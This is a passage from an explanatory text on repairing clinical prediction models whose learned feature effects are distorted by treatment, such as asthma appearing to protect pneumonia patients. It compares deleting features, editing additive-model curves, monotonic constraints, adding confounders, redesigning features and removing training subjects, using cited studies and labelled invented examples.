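7. Try to predict the deleted features from those that remain. In the dementia study, none of the ten selection runs chose sex, which Kavaklı and Tek take as a sign that other features already carried the information. Grip strength and lung capacity were among the 38, and both differ markedly between men and women. A developer who deleted sex to stop a model from using it would probably not succeed.

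8. Test both models on patients from a place where the suspected habit is different. With pooled data, leave out one study at a time.

9. Compare the patients whom each model flags at the threshold the clinic will use, separately for those with and without the main tests. Refit the original model several times to see how much the list changes anyway.

### Reading the results

The first four rows of the table apply only if the analyst has compared the deletion with random deletions and the differences are larger than the variation between splits.

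| Result after deletion | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy holds, and the remaining features cannot predict the deleted ones | The model did not need them | Leave them out |
| Accuracy holds, but the remaining features predict the deleted ones well | Proxies may have taken over | Compare predictions for patients who differ on the deleted feature |
| Accuracy falls at home but holds or rises elsewhere | The features reflected local habits | Leave them out, and expect lower scores than before |
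| Accuracy falls both at home and elsewhere | The features carried information that travels, or both sites share the same leak | Check when each value enters the record |
| Accuracy falls no more than after random deletions | The model has fewer features to work with | Do not single out the deleted group |
| The full model barely beats age alone | Most other features add little or follow age | Rank the features again within age bands |
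| Overall accuracy holds, but the flagged patients change more than after an ordinary refit | The model has shifted its weight between features | Find out who lost a place on the list, and how ill they were |
| The ranking looks more plausible, but accuracy is the same | Deleting the odd entries was enough to produce this | Do not count the new ranking as evidence about the disease |

Several rows can apply to the same model. The AMD result fits the last row, and it could also fit either of the first two, because the PageRank variant kept its accuracy without the sample-type fields. Trying to predict sample type from the other 112 features would show which of those two applies. If the prediction succeeds, the model may still be classifying people partly by the study they joined, even though age now ranks first.

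## Correcting a feature's effect without deleting it

When a model has learned the effect of a risk factor backwards, developers can often correct the effect and keep the feature, which is better than deleting it. Deletion suits a field such as sample type, which has nothing to do with the disease.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Sending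 them home because the model predicted a low risk would have deprived them of that care.

Suppose doctors send 80% of pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, but only 10% of those without asthma.

| | Intensive care | Died | Ordinary ward | Died | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 800 | 48 (6%) | 200 | 30 (15%) | 7.8% |
| No asthma | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 9,000 | 990 (11%) | 10.4% |

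Asthma raises the risk of death both with and without intensive care, yet patients with asthma die less often overall. A model given only asthma status learns the overall rates in the last column. A doctor deciding who needs intensive care wants to know the risk of death without it, which is 15% for patients with asthma and 11% for the others.

Deleting asthma and refitting the model moves part of the error to other features. Suppose that 70% of the patients with asthma wheeze, compared with 10% of the others, and wheezing has no other connection with death. The refitted model would predict a death rate of 9.3% among patients who wheeze and 10.3% among the rest, so wheezing would look protective. The real dataset included wheezing and chronic lung disease, either of which could pick up part of asthma's misleading effect in this way.

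The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients. Although they knew how to correct the asthma problem, they worried about similar errors that nobody could see, which could arise if, for example, pregnant women also received especially intensive care.

### Editing one curve

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients from the same project. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

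$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_{j} f_j(x_j)$$

Here *p* is the predicted risk, β₀ is a baseline, and $f_j$ is the curve that turns the value of feature *j* into a risk score. Their version also included ten terms for pairs of features. It reached an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using readable curves did not reduce accuracy in this comparison.

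Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time an expert could see the curve and change it. The baseline was about −2.2 in log-odds, a risk of 10%. If asthma contributes −0.4 (an invented value), the risk falls to 7%. Setting the curve to zero restores 10%, and redrawing it at +0.4 gives 14%. The other curves stay the same, so the deleted effect does not shift to wheezing.

Because the curves are independent, each faulty one needs its own edit. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably because these patients too received earlier or more intensive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe that the 1990s neural network also learned the chest-pain pattern. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it.

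Wang, Kale and colleagues built an editing tool, GAM Changer, and used it with a physician on the pneumonia model (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022). The model's predicted risk rose with age into the nineties and then fell sharply after 100, which made the oldest patients look about as safe as people 30 years younger. The team raised that part of the curve to the level of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, disproportionately women. Two who had survived were now wrongly predicted to die, so accuracy fell by 0.0004.

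Such a small loss of accuracy is a poor measure of the effect on the patients concerned, because accuracy changes only when a patient's score crosses the threshold. Adding 0.5 to a patient's score raises a 10% risk to 15%, which could decide whether a hospital admits them. The team also set the asthma curve to zero and called this conservative, since asthma may well raise the risk. In the invented hospital, the edited model would predict a risk of about 10% for patients with asthma, still well below the 15% they face on an ordinary ward.

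### Jumps at round numbers

The age curve also jumped between 86 and 87, raising the predicted risk of death by 4.89%. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though the jump could also be an artefact of the model. Wang and colleagues replaced the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects.

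In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich and colleagues (2025) search automatically for such traces of treatment decisions. In an invented example, the untreated risk of death in per cent is a tenth of a blood marker's value, and doctors halve the risk by treating everyone whose marker reaches 100. Patients at 99 then have a risk of 9.9%, those at 100 have 5%, and those at 120 have 6%. A model trained on these patients would rate somebody at 120 as safer than somebody at 90, whose risk is 9%.

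The method fits an additive model and calculates the slope of each curve around every step:

$$s_j=\frac{y_{j+1}-y_{j-1}}{t_{j+1}-t_{j-1}}$$

where the $t_j$ are the marker values at which the curve steps and the $y_j$ are the risk scores there. It then looks for places where the slope changes sign, and repeats the search on resampled patients to get a confidence interval. Lengerich and colleagues keep only peaks, because a valley usually marks a healthy range, as with potassium, where both low and high levels are dangerous.

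A peak in predicted risk just below a treatment threshold is a reason not to base treatment decisions on the unedited curve, and it suggests that doctors may be starting treatment too late. But patients on either side of a threshold can also differ in ways other than treatment. Caruana and colleagues tentatively link a smaller jump at age 67 to retirement, which may have changed people's activity and health insurance. Someone therefore has to check which treatment, if any, begins at the threshold.

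### Forcing risk to move in one direction

A developer who knows that a higher value should never mean a lower risk can build this rule into the model as a monotonic constraint. In boosted trees, the software rejects any split that would move the prediction the wrong way. In an additive model, the developer can instead correct the feature's curve after training with isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. With equal numbers of patients at each step, scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3.

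*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tested constraints on data from 435 patients in a British bladder cancer trial. The cancer returned in 45% of patients with stage Ta tumours but in only 28% of those with more advanced T1 tumours, probably because doctors treated the T1 tumours more aggressively. To see what boosted trees had learned from this data, the researchers made one feature worse for each patient and kept the rest fixed. The predicted risk fell in 74% of cases for stage, by up to 22 percentage points, and in 90% for carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the cancer.

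The usual checks missed this. After a standard adjustment, the model was well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks matched the observed ones. Its SHAP ranking looked plausible, and neither stage nor carcinoma in situ was in the top ten. Constraining seven features necessarily removed every reversal. The AUROC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them, a difference well within chance.

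With the constraint, stage ranked 17th and carcinoma in situ last of 18 features by SHAP importance, so the model still had not learned that advanced tumours are more dangerous. Abbas and colleagues consider no stage effect safer than a reversed one, because the reversal would not hold in a clinic that treats patients differently. They could not show this benefit with their data. Both models scored 0.721 on recruiting sites left out of training, perhaps because all the sites belonged to one trial.

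Other features can also undo a constraint. In InterpretML's *Monotone models*, a discussion among developers and users of additive-model software, Caruana gives the example of a dataset that contains the same feature twice. If the developer constrains one copy, the model can use the other to restore the forbidden pattern. Abbas and colleagues left out combined scores that contained stage for this reason, but treatment fields or other correlated features could still reproduce some of the reversal. Their test would not detect this because it changes one feature at a time. Comparing the constrained model's average predictions for Ta and T1 patients would be a useful addition.

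The documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* therefore recommends correcting curves after fitting. Some users in the discussion object that this only alters the output, whereas a model fitted under the constraint can adjust its other curves and may be more accurate. That adjustment is desirable when the unconstrained curve was only noisy, but harmful when it lets a treatment effect return through another feature. Correcting one curve also leaves terms for pairs of features unchanged, so those may still violate the constraint.

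Noise may have been the main problem in the prostate cancer study by Vallon and colleagues. Their neural network and boosted trees learned very different curves for cancer stage from the same 85,432 men, and constraining the directions of effects did not reduce performance. Constraints are also reasonable for measurements whose effect on risk has a well-understood direction. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* uses them so that higher creatinine cannot lower the predicted risk of kidney injury and higher urine output cannot raise it.

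However, a constraint can hide a fault in the data. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) used one to stop its model from treating a coma score of 3 as safer than a 6. The paper calls the unconstrained result a realistic reflection of its MIMIC-III training data. Breathing tubes may well explain that result, as they did the miscoded coma scores described earlier. If so, the constraint makes the curve look right but still gives deeply unconscious patients the same score as patients whom staff could not assess.

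### Adding the missing confounder

Recording who had a breathing tube would separate those two groups. Similarly, adding the place of care to the pneumonia model would let it learn all four death rates in the invented table. A doctor could then ask for the risk on an ordinary ward and get 15% for a patient with asthma and 11% for one without.

This correction works only if some patients with asthma went without intensive care and the records include the reasons. The 15% death rate comes from 30 deaths among 200 patients. If doctors kept those patients on the ward because they were only mildly ill, the rate is too low for a typical patient with asthma. More often, sicker patients go to intensive care, which can make the treatment look dangerous unless the model also has good measures of how ill they were.

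The two cancer studies show that one treatment field may not be enough to correct a feature's effect. Abbas and colleagues kept a field for whether patients had received an initial course of treatment, but the effect of stage was still reversed. Such a field does not record how intensive the treatment was. They could not add the number of doses, because doctors stop a course when the cancer returns early, so a low count would leak the outcome. Vallon and colleagues' 23 features included the type of surgery or radiotherapy, but their unconstrained models still produced implausible curves.

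### Redesigning features that depend on documentation

Some features measure something important but depend on how staff record it. Badawi (2025), in *Machine Learning Helps Develop Better ICU Benchmarking Model*, describes a lung infection that one hospital codes as pneumonia and another as sepsis. If a model predicts more deaths from sepsis, the second hospital will appear to perform better than it does, even if both hospitals have identical patients. Deleting the diagnosis would avoid this but also discard the reason for admission. Badawi recommends relying more on physiology, "even at the cost of optimal accuracy."

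*Improving ICU Risk Predictive Models Through Automation Designed for Resiliency* (2023) describes how Philips applied this approach to a model for comparing death rates between intensive-care units. The researchers redesigned the features for admission diagnosis, coma score and extreme vital signs to make them less sensitive to documentation habits, then fitted an additive model. They developed the model on 305,590 stays and tested it on 203,996. Its AUROC for death in intensive care was 0.925, compared with 0.88 for APACHE, an established scoring system.

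That comparison does not show how much the redesign contributed, since the two models differ in many other ways. A better test came from two health systems that had abruptly changed how they recorded coma scores. Among more than 120,000 of their patients, the Philips model's predictions were more stable across the change than APACHE's. The redesign therefore appears to have reduced the problem it was meant to address, though the predictions could also be more stable partly because the model relies less on coma scores.

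### Changing who is in the training data

Caruana and colleagues mention two ways to repair the pneumonia data rather than the model. Developers could retrain without patients who have asthma, but the model would then learn nothing about a group it might later have to assess. They could also relabel every patient with asthma as having died, to mark the need for care. The model would then treat these patients as high-risk, but its output would no longer be a probability of death.

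Removing patients makes more sense when they are in the wrong group. In *Attributing Cohen's d*, Snel and Schulz (2026) studied models that learn to predict age from the brain scans or blood tests of supposedly healthy people. If such a model overestimates a patient's age, researchers read the gap as a sign of disease. But if the healthy group includes people with undiagnosed diabetes, the model learns to treat their blood values as normal.

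Snel and Schulz calculated how removing each of 40,000 training subjects would change the separation between known patients and matched controls. They then dropped the 10% whose removal was predicted to increase the separation most, refitted the model and tested it on other patients and controls. The table gives the difference between the two groups' average age gaps, divided by the standard deviation.

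| Disease | All subjects | 10% removed by influence | 10% removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.60 | 1.44 | 0.60 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The people removed from the reference group for diabetes had slightly higher HbA1c than similar people who stayed, although HbA1c was not an input to the model. This supports the idea that some had undiagnosed diabetes, but the difference was only 0.16 standard deviations, so most probably did not. For kidney disease, the removed group differed more in ethnicity than in any metabolic marker. Removing them could make the reference group less representative, so a larger separation is not enough to justify the change.

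### Opinion, calibration and the right target

One objection to editing is that it replaces evidence with opinion. A data scientist who tried GAM Changer worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". In Wang and colleagues' test with seven data scientists, participants disagreed about how to treat the same curve for loan applicants with little debt. Two raised it, one for consistency and the other to avoid punishing people without debt. Another left it alone because the pattern made sense, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first.

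Clinicians face the same difficulty. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, had two physicians and a developer inspect 85 curves in a model that predicts who will return to intensive care. They took four hours and removed 18 curves. They had a sound reason to remove five of these, which were for a blood-clotting test, because the hospital had changed how it measured clotting. But they removed ten at least partly because they could not interpret them, and they noticed that they tended to invent explanations without clear evidence. Hegselmann and colleagues expect another team would have made different choices.

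The researchers also say that the inspection improved performance, but this is true only in comparison with the full 85-curve model, whose AUROC rose from 0.646 to 0.680. Five of the removed curves combined two features each, and the model had scored 0.681 before they were added. Removing the other 13 therefore made almost no difference to AUROC. Average precision fell from 0.130 to 0.119, a change smaller than the variation between data splits.

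Editing can also worsen calibration. In the invented hospital, setting the asthma curve to zero makes the model predict about 102 deaths per 1,000 patients with asthma, when only 78 died. The unedited model would score better on an ordinary test. As Caruana points out, learning these patterns improves a model's test score because the test patients received the same care as the training patients.

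Caruana replies that a model's correctness depends on its use. The unedited pneumonia model suits an insurer, who wants to know what will happen under usual care. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know the risk without it, so observed deaths among treated patients are the wrong target. For the doctor's purpose, the edited model is more accurate because it predicts 102 deaths, compared with the unedited model's 78, and 150 would be expected on an ordinary ward.

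This reply is convincing for asthma, where doctors knew about the special treatment. It justifies moving away from the observed risk but does not establish how far, and a curve redrawn by hand is a guess until it is compared with data from untreated patients. The reply also does not cover every edit. The fall in risk after age 100 probably came from having too few patients, so the case for changing it rests on caution, which has a downside. In a model for childhood sepsis, the physician working with Wang and colleagues accepted more false alarms to avoid missing sick children. Wang and colleagues note that prostate cancer screening would call for the opposite preference.

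Developers can make edits easier to challenge by recording a reason for each one, as GAM Changer allows, and by publishing results for the affected patients before and after the edit. Expert-augmented machine learning penalises rules that experts dispute. It applies one stated formula to every rule but still depends on the experts' opinions.

### Choosing a repair

Each repair suits a different problem:

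| Problem | Repair | Why it is better than deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment has reversed the effect of a real risk factor | Edit the curve in an additive model | Correlated features cannot take over the reversed effect |
| The direction is well established, but the curve is noisy | Constrain the direction | The model keeps the useful part of the measurement |
| The records show who was treated, and some similar patients were not | Add the treatment as a feature | The model can estimate the risk without treatment |
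| Hospitals record an important finding in different ways | Redesign the feature | The model keeps the finding and depends less on local habits |
| Some training patients are in the wrong group | Correct their labels or remove them | Deleting a feature would leave the mislabelled patients in the data |

Each repaired model needs the same external tests and comparison of flagged patients as a model retrained without the feature. If treatment caused the original error, untreated patients are the most useful ones to test on.
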